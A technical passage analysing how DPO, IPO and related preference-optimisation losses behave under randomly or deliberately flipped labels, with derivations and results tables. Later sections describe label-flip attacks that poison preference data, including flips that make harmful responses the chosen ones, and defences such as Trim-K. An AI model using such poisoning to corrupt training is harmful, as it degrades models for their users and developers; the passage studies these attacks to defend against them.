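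Average win rates also depend on which responses the data contain. Suppose people prefer response $a$ to $b$ and to $c$ 51% of the time, and prefer $b$ to $c$ 99% of the time. If all three appear equally often, $b$ has the highest average win rate and IPO raises its probability most, although people slightly prefer $a$. Chen, He and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution avoids this problem for every set of preferences. They also prove that IPO preserves the preference order whenever preferences grow stronger with distance in the ranking, as they do under Bradley-Terry. DPO also ranks $b$ first in this example.

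Repeated training poses another problem for the finite target. Developers often let the trained model write responses for the next round, and sometimes make it the new reference model. Chen, He and colleagues show that some settings lead to endless oscillation or a policy that concentrates on very few responses. The target limits the gap only relative to the current reference model. If a flipped pair stays in the dataset and the reference model is replaced after every round, each round shifts a fully fitted model's log-odds by another 2 towards the worse response. After three rounds, the odds have shifted by a factor of about 400.

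### What the target leaves free

IPO limits the ratio between two responses' probabilities but not the probabilities themselves, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out. Both log-probabilities could fall by 10 without changing the gap or the loss, so IPO doesn't rule out the likelihood displacement seen with SimPO.

Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique best policy when the comparisons cover every response the reference model can write. They also show that if the data compare only two of three actions, infinitely many policies minimise the loss, because it fixes the ratio between those two actions' probabilities and leaves the third probability free. Incomplete coverage is the realistic case, since a language model can write far more responses than any dataset compares. This weakens the case that IPO keeps the policy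 near the reference model, but it does not favour DPO, which leaves the same freedom.

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, object that both losses move the model even on prompts where it needs no improvement. Every gap starts at zero, and both losses fall as the gap moves away from zero, even if the reference model is already optimal. They prove, under mild assumptions, that a broad family of losses including DPO and IPO cannot improve poor answers without harming some optimal ones. A flipped label on a prompt the model already answers optimally makes this movement more damaging. Adjusting $\tau$ in IPO can limit the movement, but that also limits the improvement on prompts where the reference model answers badly.

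### Summing or averaging log-probabilities

A target of 2 means different things depending on how the loss computes a response's log-probability. The derivation uses the log-probability of the whole response, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. An implementation that divides each sum by the response's length applies the target to per-token averages instead.

For two responses of 200 tokens, a target of 2 for the summed log-ratios requires an average change of 0.01 per token between them. Making a single token in the chosen response 7.4 times as probable would be enough to reach it. If the log-ratios are averaged over tokens instead, the same target requires a change of 2 per token, or 400 in total. A fully fitted flipped pair would then be 200 times further from the reference model, measured by the total log-ratio, even though $\tau$ and the printed loss look the same.

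Developers can compensate with a larger $\tau$, but no single value makes the two versions equivalent, because the limit on the total change grows with response length under averaging and stays fixed under summing. For example, setting $\tau=50$ restores a total change of 2 for pairs of 200-token responses, but allows only 0.5 for pairs of 50-token responses.

The advantage of averaging is that it requires the same change per token in short and long responses, as SimPO's scores do. But it breaks the link between the target and the drift penalty, because Azar and colleagues derived that link for whole-response probabilities. Chen, Malladi and colleagues note that it is unclear how to sample text from a length-normalised likelihood. A limit on the averaged gap is therefore harder to translate into a limit on how often the model writes the worse response.

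## Which losses keep the same optimum under random flips

IPO's finite target limits how far one wrong label can move a model, but wrong labels still change the optimum. A noise-tolerant loss has the same optimum on clean data and on data with symmetric label noise at a rate below one half. Neither DPO nor IPO is noise-tolerant. The evidence on tolerance is mostly mathematical and assumes unlimited data, so it describes where training would end, not how well a model trained on limited data performs.

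### How flips move the optimum of DPO and IPO

Suppose that a share $P$ of people prefer the first of two responses, and that each label then flips with probability $\eta$. DPO's best solution reproduces the share of labels that the first response wins, so the learned probability moves from $P$ to

$$P+(1-2P)\,\eta$$

as Liang and colleagues prove. With a 90% preference and 20% of labels flipped, DPO learns a probability of 74%, and its best gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05. The noise multiplies the distance from one half by $1-2\eta$, which is 0.6 here. The majority therefore stays the majority, and near-ties hardly move (a 55% preference becomes 53%). Adding a margin changes the best gap but doesn't make the logistic loss tolerant.

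IPO shrinks the gap itself by the same factor. Take a target of 2 and a response that everyone prefers, and suppose that equivalent comparisons recur many times. The average loss is

$$(1-\eta)(g-2)^2+\eta(g+2)^2 = g^2-4(1-2\eta)g+4$$

which is smallest at $g=2(1-2\eta)$. With 20% of labels flipped, the best gap is 1.2 instead of 2, and it keeps the right sign as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong.

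Up to a constant, this average equals the clean IPO loss with its target multiplied by $1-2\eta$. Symmetric noise therefore has the same effect on IPO as raising $\tau$, here from 0.25 to 0.42. A developer who knew the noise rate could restore the clean optimum by lowering $\tau$ to 0.15, which raises the target to 3.33. But a flipped pair that the model can adjust separately would then reach a gap of 3.33 in favour of the worse response.

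In an appendix, Liang and colleagues give a counterexample to show that IPO is not noise-tolerant. For one prompt and one fixed pair of responses with a known correct order, the best gap is $\frac{1}{2\tau}$ on clean labels and $\frac{1-2\eta}{2\tau}$ on noisy ones. The shrinkage result uses the same calculation and also assumes that one comparison receives many independently flipped labels. The conclusions differ only because noise tolerance requires an identical optimum, whereas the shrinkage result requires only an optimum with the same sign.

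The assumption that each pair is labelled repeatedly matters more in practice. If a flipped pair appears only once, there are no correct labels to offset the wrong one, so its gap can still end at 2 in favour of the worse response.

### Losses that add up to a constant

Let $\ell(g)$ be the loss for a label and $\ell(-g)$ the loss for the opposite label. If the two always sum to a constant $K$, the average loss under symmetric noise is

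$$(1-\eta)\,\ell(g)+\eta\,\ell(-g) = (1-2\eta)\,\ell(g)+\eta K$$

With a symmetric loss, random flips rescale the clean loss and add a constant, and neither change moves the minimum. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a loss ranks any two reward models in the same order on noisy data as on clean data. The result therefore also covers models that can't fit every comparison and have to trade some off against others.

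For the logistic loss, $\ell(-g)=\ell(g)+g$, so the average loss under noise is $\ell(g)+\eta g$. The extra term has constant slope $\eta$, so minimising the loss pushes the gap $g$ towards the wrong label more than it would without noise.

The sigmoid loss, $\sigma(-g)$, is symmetric. It equals the probability the model assigns to the opposite label, and its gradient weight, $\sigma(g)\sigma(-g)$, is the same at $g$ and $-g$. In the earlier example, one pair in ten is flipped and the model ranks every pair correctly by a distance of 3. Every pair has a weight of 0.045, so the flipped pairs account for 10% of the total weight, compared with 69% under the logistic loss.

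A symmetric loss can be convex only if it is a straight line. If $\ell(g)$ is convex, then $K-\ell(-g)$ is concave, but symmetry makes these the same function. No gap minimizes the linear loss $1-g$. When Nishimori and colleagues trained small networks on clean labels to judge which of two handwritten digits was larger, the linear loss reached 77.7% accuracy, compared with 89.8% for the logistic loss and 91.2% for the sigmoid loss. The sigmoid loss is bounded, but it is nearly flat where the gap is strongly negative, so training can stall there.

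It may be enough for a loss to keep the correct ranking of responses, which is a weaker requirement than keeping the same optimum. Nishimori and colleagues prove that a reward model with the correct ranking leads to a policy with a higher average true reward than the reference model's. They also argue that a broad class of losses, including the logistic and squared losses, recovers this ranking given unlimited data on every pair. Symmetric noise with a flip rate below one half never changes which response the majority of labels favours, so DPO and IPO should still recover the ranking under such noise.

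That argument works only if one set of scores minimises the loss on every pair at once, and such a set may not exist. In the earlier three-response example, people prefer $a$ to $b$ 51% of the time, $a$ to $c$ 51% of the time, and $b$ to $c$ 99% of the time. DPO and IPO both rank $b$ first, even without flips. The sigmoid loss favours the correct order because, with very large score gaps, its total over the three comparisons approaches 0.99 for $a$, $b$, $c$ and 1.01 for $b$, $a$, $c$.

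Tolerance also depends on every pair having the same flip rate. If the rate varies, a symmetric loss in effect multiplies each pair's loss by one minus twice its flip rate. A clear-cut pair with 5% flips then counts nine times as much as a near-tie with 45%. When fitting one pair better means fitting another worse, this weighting can change which model is best.

Nishimori and colleagues extend their result to errors that depend on which response appears first, because swapping the two responses also reverses the label. Their example is an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's. But this annotator mislabels every pair in which GPT-3.5's answer is better, and the theorem requires error rates below one half. Those pairs have a multiplier of −1, so the loss trains the model to rank them wrongly. The researchers acknowledge that real noise often depends on the pair, for example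 when similar responses are mislabelled more often, and that their theory doesn't cover this.

### ROPO's mixture of two losses

Liang and colleagues combine the sigmoid loss with DPO's loss:

$$L=\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\Big[-\log\sigma(g)+\alpha\,\sigma(-g)\Big], \qquad \alpha\ge 1$$

The gradient weight is $\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\sigma(-g)\,(1+\alpha\,\sigma(g))$, where the leading fraction scales the maximum weight to 1. The paper's main experiments use $\alpha=14$. The table divides each gradient weight by its value at a gap of $g=0$.

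| Gap | DPO | Sigmoid loss alone | ROPO, $\alpha=14$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1.99 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| −2 | 1.76 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| +2 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

ROPO's gradient, unlike DPO's, is largest near a gap of zero, and it falls to about a quarter of its maximum on pairs where the model strongly disagrees with the label. This protects a correct ranking that the model has learned from other data, but it gives no protection at the first step, when every gap is zero. Once the model has learned a wrong label and the gap is +2, ROPO's relative gradient towards the error is larger than DPO's.

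The smaller push also slows the correction of hard pairs with correct labels. If a gap moves freely at the relative speeds in the table, climbing from −5 to zero takes 3 units of time under DPO, 11 under ROPO and 40 under the sigmoid loss alone. Liang and colleagues keep part of DPO's loss partly because its stronger push may help on clean data.

The sigmoid loss also encourages overconfidence. If the first response wins a share $q$ of the labels and the model gives it probability $p$, the average loss is $q(1-p)+(1-q)p$. This is linear in $p$, so its minimum is at $p=1$ when $q$ is above one half and at $p=0$ when $q$ is below one half. A response that wins only 51% of the labels therefore gets probability 1 at the minimum. Liang and colleagues give this as another reason to keep some of DPO's loss, whose softer probabilities might help avoid discrimination against minorities.

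The mixture's optimum moves much less than DPO's under random flips, although the mixture is not exactly noise-tolerant. With $\alpha=14$, a 90% preference produces a learned probability of 99.2% on clean labels and 96.5% with 20% of labels flipped. The same flips lower DPO's probability from 90% to 74%. The mixture also exaggerates weak preferences, turning a 55% preference into a learned probability of 79% on clean labels.

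ROPO also discards the pairs with the highest loss between rounds of training. Liang and colleagues argue that DPO's loss separates flipped pairs from clean ones poorly while the model is still training. If 30% of labels are flipped and one response is truly preferred 60% of the time, DPO's loss is lowest when the model gives that response a 54% probability of being preferred. An error of 4 percentage points can then be enough for a clean pair to have as high a loss as a flipped one. The sigmoid loss is lowest at a probability of 100%, so by their account the error can be as large as 50 points before this happens.

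In both cases, however, the condition only ensures that the model ranks the pairs correctly. On Reddit summaries with deliberate flips, flipped pairs made up 60% of the highest-loss fifth for the ROPO model and about 34% for the DPO model. For any given model, the two losses sort pairs identically, because both fall as the gap grows, so ROPO's advantage must come from how each loss trains the model.

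To replace a discarded pair, ROPO has the model generate three new responses to the same prompt. It pairs each of them with both original responses, always labels the original as chosen, and keeps the pair with the lowest loss. This can introduce label errors when the new response is better than the original.

### Conservative and robust DPO

Other methods correct DPO's loss using an assumed noise rate $\varepsilon$. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare conservative DPO, which they credit to Eric Mitchell, with their own robust DPO. With $\ell(g)=-\log\sigma(g)$, the formulas are

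$$L_{\text{conservative}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(g)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-g)$$

$$L_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(g)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-g)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The formulas for conservative DPO and robust DPO are easy to confuse. Conservative DPO adds the loss for the opposite label and robust DPO subtracts it, so a version with a plus sign is conservative DPO even if a paper calls it something else. Liang and colleagues print conservative DPO with its two weights swapped, which would train the model towards the rejected response.

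Conservative DPO is a form of label smoothing, so it moves the learned probability further towards one half. In the example with a 90% preference and 20% of labels flipped, the noise reduces the share of labels for the better response to 74%. Conservative DPO with $\varepsilon=0.2$ then reduces the learned probability to 64%, so setting $\varepsilon$ to the correct noise rate doesn't restore the clean optimum. Noise leaves the optimum unchanged only when $\varepsilon$ is one half, but then the loss no longer depends on the label and the model learns nothing.

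Conservative DPO does provide a finite target. For a pair with a single label, the best gap is $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, or 1.39 with $\varepsilon=0.2$. Like IPO, it limits how firmly the model can learn an isolated wrong label, but it also keeps the gradient bounded, which IPO does not. Developers can therefore use $\varepsilon$ to set this limit without knowing the true noise rate.

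Robust DPO needs the true rate. When $\varepsilon$ is correct, a clean label survives with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and the average loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(g)-\varepsilon\ell(-g)\big]+\varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(-g)-\varepsilon\ell(g)\big]}{1-2\varepsilon}=\ell(g)$$

because $(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2=1-2\varepsilon$. The average equals the clean DPO loss at every gap, so the best solution is the same too. The next table shows what happens when developers assume the wrong rate. The true rate is 20%, the true preference is 90% and the best gap on clean data is 2.20.

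| Assumed rate $\varepsilon$ | Best gap, conservative DPO | Best gap, robust DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (plain DPO) | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 1.39 |
| 20% | 0.59 | 2.20 |
| 30% | 0.39 | Infinite |

If the assumed flip rate is too low, the correction removes only part of the shrinkage. If it is too high, there may be no finite optimum, because the corrected share of people who prefer the first response can exceed 100%.

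Chowdhury and colleagues assume a known noise rate in their theory, but in practice they choose the rate by cross-validation. Noisy held-out labels can still be used for this because accuracy has the same symmetry as the sigmoid loss, so symmetric flips don't change which model scores highest on average. But accuracy depends only on the ranking, so it can't distinguish between assumed rates that produce the same ranking with different gaps.

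Robust DPO corrects for flipped labels on average over many labels, but it does not protect individual pairs. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, its push on a flipped pair is 1.21 at a gap of −2 and 0.45 at +2, compared with 0.88 and 0.12 under plain DPO. The method works because correct pairs also push harder and outnumber the flipped ones. At this $\varepsilon$, the push towards the worse response never falls below one third, so a model that can adjust a flipped pair separately memorises the error faster than under plain DPO. Even a perfect correction only restores the optimum DPO would have with clean labels, which is an infinite gap when the preference is unanimous.

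The correction also makes individual losses vary more. At a gap of 2 in favour of the better response, the robust loss is −0.54 for a correct label and 2.79 for a flipped one. Their weighted average is 0.13, as it should be, but a small dataset may contain too many or too few flips for the errors to cancel.

Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper bound on the reward that the trained policy loses relative to the best one. It applies to log-linear policies, whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features of the prompt and response, apart from a normalising constant. With $d$ parameters and $n$ pairs, and assuming that the starting model's responses cover the features well, the bound is proportional to

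$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Keeping the same bound as on clean data takes 2.8 times as many pairs when 20% of labels are flipped, and 25 times as many when 40% are. The bound is only an upper limit, so training may need less extra data than this.

There is a simpler way to use a known noise rate, which is to train on the exact likelihood of the noisy labels:

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(g)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-g)\big]$$

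With the correct $\varepsilon$, this loss again gives a best gap of 2.20 in the example. Chowdhury and colleagues reject it because its average differs from the clean DPO loss, but that difference doesn't affect the optimum. The push is also weaker on strongly contradicted pairs, at 0.23 for a gap of −2 and 0.02 for a gap of −5, so, like ROPO, this loss would be slow to correct hard pairs whose labels are right.

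### When an attacker chooses the flips

An attacker can choose which labels to flip, so the guarantees for symmetric noise don't apply. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) presents a defence for log-linear policies against an attacker who flips at most $K$ of $N$ labels.

Their method uses the fact that flipping a label changes DPO's gradient by a constant amount. In a log-linear policy, the gradient of the log-probability gap between the two responses is always $v$, the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's. Reversing the label therefore shifts the pair's gradient by $\beta v$ at every stage of training. Developers can calculate the size of this shift, $\beta\lVert v\rVert$, before training begins. The size is the same whichever response is labelled as chosen, so an attacker can't hide a pair from this calculation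 by flipping its label.

Trim-K removes the $K$ pairs with the largest possible shifts. Soft-Trim-K keeps them but gives them smaller pair weights, with the smallest for the pair whose flip would matter most. Both methods discount the pairs whose responses differ most in their features, even if the labels are correct, and neither tries to identify the flipped labels.

Yang and colleagues bound how far Trim-K's gradient on the attacked data can be from DPO's gradient on the clean data. If $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th largest possible shift, the difference is at most

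$$\frac{K s_{(K+1)}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}+\frac{K s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}$$

The first term covers the harm from discarding clean data, and the second covers flips among the remaining pairs. Without any defence, $K$ flips can change DPO's average gradient by at most $\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}$, which is never larger than the bound for trimming, so the bound doesn't prove that trimming helps. Trimming can still be better in practice if discarding the clean pairs does less harm than the bound allows, and Yang and colleagues note that their guarantee doesn't rank the methods.

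They tested the defence on 160,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with 30% of the labels flipped. The policy was a linear model on 384-dimensional text embeddings, not a language model. They measured its KL divergence from a policy trained by DPO on clean labels, so lower is better. When the attack flipped the pairs with the largest shifts, the divergence was 0.155 for DPO, 0.064 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 for Trim-K. This attack suits the defence unusually well, because Trim-K, given the correct $K$, removes exactly the pairs that the attacker flipped.

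Another attack flipped labels chosen to steer the model towards a particular policy. For this attack, Yang and colleagues added a penalty for moving the parameters away from their reference values. Trim-K with the penalty had a divergence of 0.118, compared with 0.130 for DPO with the same penalty. In further tests on three datasets, the trimmed versions with the penalty beat DPO when 20 to 30% of labels were flipped. With fewer flips, discarding data and applying the penalty could do more harm than the attack.

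Developers also need an upper limit, $K$, on the number of flips. If they set it too low, the guarantee fails, and if they set it too high, they discard more clean data. The log-linear assumption is also a problem for language models, because in a neural network the direction in which a pair's gap changes depends on the current parameters. The pairs with the largest shifts before training may therefore not be the most influential ones later. For nonlinear policies, Yang and colleagues report only preliminary experiments with small ones.

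## Experiments with deliberately flipped labels

Experimenters can measure how much wrong labels damage a training run by flipping some of a dataset's labels and training the same model on the clean and corrupted copies. The drop in score as flips increase is more informative than the score at any one noise rate, because a method that does better on clean data may stay ahead on flipped data without being robust to the flips. That seems to have happened with geometric-averaged DPO and γ-PO, which scored higher than their baselines at every noise rate but declined slightly more.

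### DPO and IPO under random flips

Liang and colleagues compared ROPO with DPO, IPO and two corrected versions of DPO. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B on three datasets after randomly flipping 0, 20 or 40% of the labels. The original labels came from GPT-4's scores for UltraFeedback and Alpaca Comparison, and from people for the Reddit summaries.

GPT-4 also judged the results. For the first two datasets, it compared the models' answers to 805 AlpacaEval prompts with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. For the third, it compared 500 summaries with the chosen summaries in the dataset. The table gives win rates from the May 2024 version of the paper, with ties counting as half a win.

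| Model and training data | DPO at 0, 20 and 40% flips | IPO at 0, 20 and 40% flips | DPO's decline | IPO's decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 90.6, 86.2, 82.7 | 88.5, 87.3, 82.9 | 7.9 | 5.6 |
| Mistral, Alpaca Comparison | 69.8, 68.3, 65.8 | 68.7, 64.6, 61.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Mistral, Reddit summaries | 63.0, 56.8, 49.6 | 62.0, 57.0, 45.2 | 13.4 | 16.8 |
| Llama 2, UltraFeedback | 60.5, 56.2, 54.0 | 59.8, 55.4, 50.1 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
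| Llama 2, Alpaca Comparison | 51.1, 46.1, 44.7 | 51.8, 50.6, 49.6 | 6.3 | 2.2 |
| Llama 2, Reddit summaries | 56.8, 42.4, 35.2 | 54.2, 50.8, 51.6 | 21.6 | 2.6 |

When the share of flipped labels rose from 0 to 40%, IPO declined less than DPO in three settings and more in the other three. Its average decline was 7.3 points, against about 10 for DPO, but this advantage comes entirely from Llama 2 on the Reddit summaries. Without that setting, the averages are 8.3 points for IPO and 7.6 for DPO. IPO looks better at 20% flips, where its decline was smaller than DPO's in four settings, equal in one and larger in one.

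The table has no error bars. Based on the number of prompts alone, the difference between two declines has a standard error of up to about 3.5 points on AlpacaEval and 4.5 on the summaries. The 19-point difference for Llama 2 on the summaries is far larger than that, but none of the other five differences is much larger than one standard error.

Retraining with a different seed adds more variation. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) trained DPO on clean UltraFeedback with three random seeds and compared the models with a fixed DPO model. The win rate had a standard deviation of 2.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.8 on Vicuna, which has only 80 questions. Most of the differences between IPO and DPO could come from the choice of seed.

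For Mistral on UltraFeedback, Liang and colleagues also took DPO's clean score from the published result of Zephyr, an existing DPO model, instead of training their own. Part of DPO's 7.9-point decline there could therefore reflect differences in training. Between 20 and 40% flips, where they trained both models themselves, DPO lost 3.5 points and IPO lost 4.5.

The experiments on flipped data reused the learning rate and $\beta$ that had performed best in a search on clean data. The best $\beta$ was 0.1 for dialogue and 0.5 for summaries. If these values also applied to IPO, as the description suggests, its finite target was 5 for dialogue and 1 for summaries. A target of 5 restrains the model only weakly, because it lets one flipped pair multiply the odds of the worse response by about 150. A target of 1 is much stricter, but IPO's largest decline and one of its smallest both occurred at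 that setting.

The table also understates the harm that longer training does to DPO on the summaries. The DPO scores it lists for flipped data are higher than those after the third pass, which is the pass ROPO's scores come from. With 40% of labels flipped, DPO's win rate after the third pass was 44.6% for Mistral, compared with 49.6% in the table, and 33.6% for Llama 2, compared with 35.2%.

Robust DPO, which corrects the loss for an assumed noise rate, showed a more consistent pattern than IPO. It scored below DPO in all six settings on clean data, and 0.5 to 10.8 points above DPO in all six with 40% of labels flipped. But Liang and colleagues tuned its assumed noise rate separately for each flip rate, an advantage DPO and IPO did not have.

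### The loss without the filtering

ROPO's win rate fell by 3.4 points for Mistral on UltraFeedback and stayed above 75% at every noise rate on the Reddit summaries. But ROPO combines a new loss with filtering and newly generated pairs, so these results don't show what the loss contributes. Liang and colleagues separated the parts in an ablation with Mistral on UltraFeedback.

| Method | 0% flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
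|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.60 | 86.21 | 82.67 |
| ROPO's loss alone | 89.19 | 87.58 | 86.34 |
| Loss and filtering | 89.44 | 88.20 | 88.07 |
| Loss, filtering and new pairs | 91.06 | 88.63 | 87.70 |

At 40% flips, the loss alone beat DPO by 3.7 points, or about 30 of the 805 prompts. Filtering added another 1.7 points, and adding the new pairs lowered the score by 0.4. The paper describes filtering as the most effective part, but in this table changing the loss contributed more at both 20% and 40% flips. On clean labels, the loss alone scored 1.4 points below DPO, as expected if it also discounts correct labels to which the model assigns low probability.

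The new pairs helped most on clean data, where they added 1.6 points. On the Reddit summaries, the full ROPO method beat DPO by 16 points with Mistral before anyone flipped a label. Liang and colleagues take such leads as a sign that the original data contain many wrong labels, but the new pairs could explain part of the lead.

Nishimori and colleagues also tested ROPO's loss without the method's other parts. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for one pass on 20,000 pairs, with $\beta=0.1$ for every method, and flipped up to 40% of the labels at random. GPT-4o-mini judged the helpfulness of each answer against a reference answer. The comparison includes two symmetric losses: the sigmoid loss and the ramp loss, which replaces the sigmoid's curve with a straight slope between two flat ends.

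| Loss | Anthropic dialogues, 0% → 40% flips | Decline | UltraFeedback, 0% → 40% flips | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 → 79.6 | 4.9 | 60.3 → 55.5 | 4.8 |
| ROPO's loss | 86.3 → 81.2 | 5.1 | 62.9 → 58.4 | 4.5 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 → 82.1 | 3.7 | 63.3 → 60.7 | 2.6 |
| Ramp | 85.5 → 79.7 | 5.8 | 61.2 → 59.5 | 1.7 |

Here ROPO's loss performed better than DPO's before any labels were flipped, and its performance declined about as much by 40% flips. It was more resistant at 20% flips on UltraFeedback, where its score did not fall while DPO's fell 2 points. The sigmoid loss declined less than DPO on both datasets, which fits the theory, although the difference on the Anthropic dialogues is only 1.2 points. The researchers averaged over ten seeds and ran significance tests, but the seeds varied only the generated answers, so the tests don't account for variation from retraining. Robust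 DPO was given the true noise rate in this experiment and still did no better than DPO.

Nishimori and colleagues also ran a small test of a loss with a margin, the hinge loss $\max(0,\,1-g)$, in their experiment with handwritten digits. This loss penalises gaps below 1 and gives no incentive to widen the gap beyond that, so it combines a fixed margin with a ceiling. They trained the networks for 100 passes over 10,000 pairs and averaged the accuracy over five seeds.

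| Share of labels flipped | Logistic loss | Hinge loss | Sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.8% | 89.4% | 91.2% |
| 10% | 80.8% | 81.2% | 88.9% |
| 20% | 73.9% | 74.5% | 85.6% |
| 30% | 66.2% | 66.5% | 80.9% |
| 40% | 58.3% | 57.6% | 68.8% |

Accuracy fell as steeply with the hinge loss as with the logistic loss. The hinge loss has a ceiling on how far it will widen the score gap between two digits, but until a flipped pair reaches that ceiling, the loss pushes at full strength towards the wrong label. Accuracy depends only on which digit scores higher, not on the size of the gap. Language models usually train for one to three passes over the data, so this result may exaggerate the harm flipped labels would do to them.

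### Margins that adapt to the gap

Cho and colleagues ran a second test of γ-PO, which gives smaller margins to pairs with small or negative gaps. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on two datasets, Nectar and ORPO-mix, with 0, 20 or 30% of the labels swapped at random. They used a reward model to compare each method's answers with those of DPO trained on the same data, so 50% means a tie with DPO at that noise rate. The table shows averages over three benchmarks.

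| Method | Nectar at 0, 20 and 30% flips | ORPO-mix at 0, 20 and 30% flips |
|---|---|---|
| γ-PO | 47.7, 48.0, 50.3 | 49.7, 48.6, 51.1 |
| ROPO | 25.9, 56.5, 69.3 | 50.3, 62.0, 68.7 |
| PLC-DPO | 50.0, 56.5, 72.3 | 50.9, 60.5, 69.5 |

γ-PO stayed within 2.3 points of DPO throughout, while ROPO and PLC-DPO pulled far ahead as flips increased. This is the clearest evidence so far that γ-PO's margins give little protection against random flips. It is also what one would expect from margins that never fall below zero.

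A smaller test with Qwen2.5-1.5B compared γ-PO with DPO trained on clean labels, using the Vicuna questions. γ-PO's win rate fell from 52.5% when it was also trained on clean labels to 31.3% when 30% of its training labels were flipped. There is no score for DPO trained on the same flipped data, so the test doesn't show whether γ-PO did better or worse than DPO would have.

PLC-DPO also uses the model's gap as evidence about the label, but it can reverse the label. It measures how far the gap lies above or below the recent average and splits the pair's weight among three losses: the ordinary DPO loss, the same loss with the label reversed, and a loss that pulls the gap towards zero. Early in training it uses only the ordinary loss, because the gaps carry little information.

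The gap is a far from perfect indicator of flipped labels. With 20% of labels flipped, a randomly chosen flipped pair looked more suspect than a randomly chosen unflipped one 73% of the time. The average weight on the reversed loss was 0.47 for flipped pairs and 0.20 for unflipped pairs. Because unflipped pairs were four times as common, they still received about 62% of the total weight on the reversed loss, before an adjustment that discounts uncertain cases. Some of the unflipped labels may have been wrong in the original data.

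ROPO's 25.9% on clean Nectar shows how much a robust method can hurt performance when the labels are good. A developer who doesn't know the noise rate can't tell from the 30% noise column alone whether to use ROPO.

### Flips that depend on the content

Random flips leave no pattern for the model to learn. Xu and colleagues instead used a rule that gave each pair a flip probability based on response length, perplexity (how improbable the text is to the model) and the gap. They flipped the pairs with high probabilities and adjusted the rule to reach the desired noise rate. They had first removed UltraFeedback pairs with score differences of 0.5 or less, which excluded many of the near-ties on which people are most likely to make mistakes.

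The experiments compared DPO and SimPO on accuracy and win rate. Accuracy is how often a model's implicit rewards agree with clean held-out labels. Win rate is how often the trained model's answers were judged better than those of the model it started from, on 1,000 prompts. DeepSeek-V3 judged Pythia's answers, and GPT-4o judged those of the larger models. The HH-Golden dataset consists of Anthropic dialogues with improved chosen responses.

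| Model and data | Flips | DPO: accuracy, win rate | SimPO: accuracy, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 10% | 61.8, 60.1 | 63.7, 51.2 |
| | 40% | 51.9, 64.4 | 51.8, 55.8 |
| Pythia-1B, HH-Golden | 10% | 93.5, 34.1 | 93.6, 30.0 |
| | 40% | 58.6, 26.9 | 60.9, 27.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 20% | 73.9, 62.9 | 66.6, 62.8 |
| | 40% | 65.0, 56.1 | 57.1, 39.0 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 20% | 71.4, 45.8 | 67.0, 54.8 |
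| | 40% | 62.1, 35.4 | 63.8, 45.0 |

SimPO's fixed margin gave no consistent protection. With Llama, SimPO's win rate fell by 24 points as the share of flipped labels rose from 20% to 40%, while DPO's fell by 7. With Mistral, both win rates fell by about 10 points, and SimPO's remained higher. SimPO also differs from DPO in using length normalisation and no reference model, so neither result isolates the effect of the margin.

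The HH-Golden accuracies suggest that the models learned the flipping rule. A model that learned the corrupted labels perfectly, including the rule, would agree with the clean test labels only on pairs that the rule does not flip, so its accuracy would be about 80, 70 and 60% at noise rates of 20, 30 and 40%. DPO scored 83.5, 73.3 and 58.6%, and SimPO scored 82.8, 73.3 and 60.9%. Neither a margin nor a cap on the gap can correct for the rule, because most of the labels for the kind of pair it flips are wrong.

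Xu and colleagues' method, FA-DPO, estimates a separate flip probability for each pair. It maintained 98.8% accuracy on HH-Golden with 40% of labels flipped. The test suits FA-DPO well because its estimator has the same logistic form as the model that produced the flips and uses some of the same features, although the researchers limited the estimator to response length to make the match imperfect.

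A model's ranking accuracy can stay high while the answers it writes get much worse. Flipping 10% of the HH-Golden labels lowered DPO's accuracy only from 98.9 to 93.5%, but it lowered the win rate from 87.0 to 34.1%, so the trained model wrote worse answers than the model it started from. The chosen and rejected responses in this dataset differ greatly in style, which Xu and colleagues suggest encourages overfitting. On UltraFeedback, by contrast, Pythia's win rate with DPO rose from 56.4 to 64.7% as the share of flipped labels increased from 20 to 30%, while its accuracy fell.

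Afzali and colleagues compared IPO and DPO on biased data, training Llama-2-7B for three passes at five times the learning rate that Liang's team chose. In one experiment, they flipped labels so that the more harmful response became the chosen one. They used a reward model to score the trained models' answers to 250 prompts, with higher scores meaning more harmful answers. DPO scored 3.51, 3.64 and 3.67 at 5, 10 and 15% noise, while IPO scored 3.34, 3.25 and 3.57.

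IPO was slightly less harmful than DPO at each rate, but its score rose more between the lowest and highest rates, by 0.23 compared with 0.16. CNRPO, the researchers' own method, had much lower scores of 2.54, 2.72 and 2.94, but they rose the most, by 0.40. CNRPO first learns each bias from a separate set of examples, which DPO and IPO did not have.

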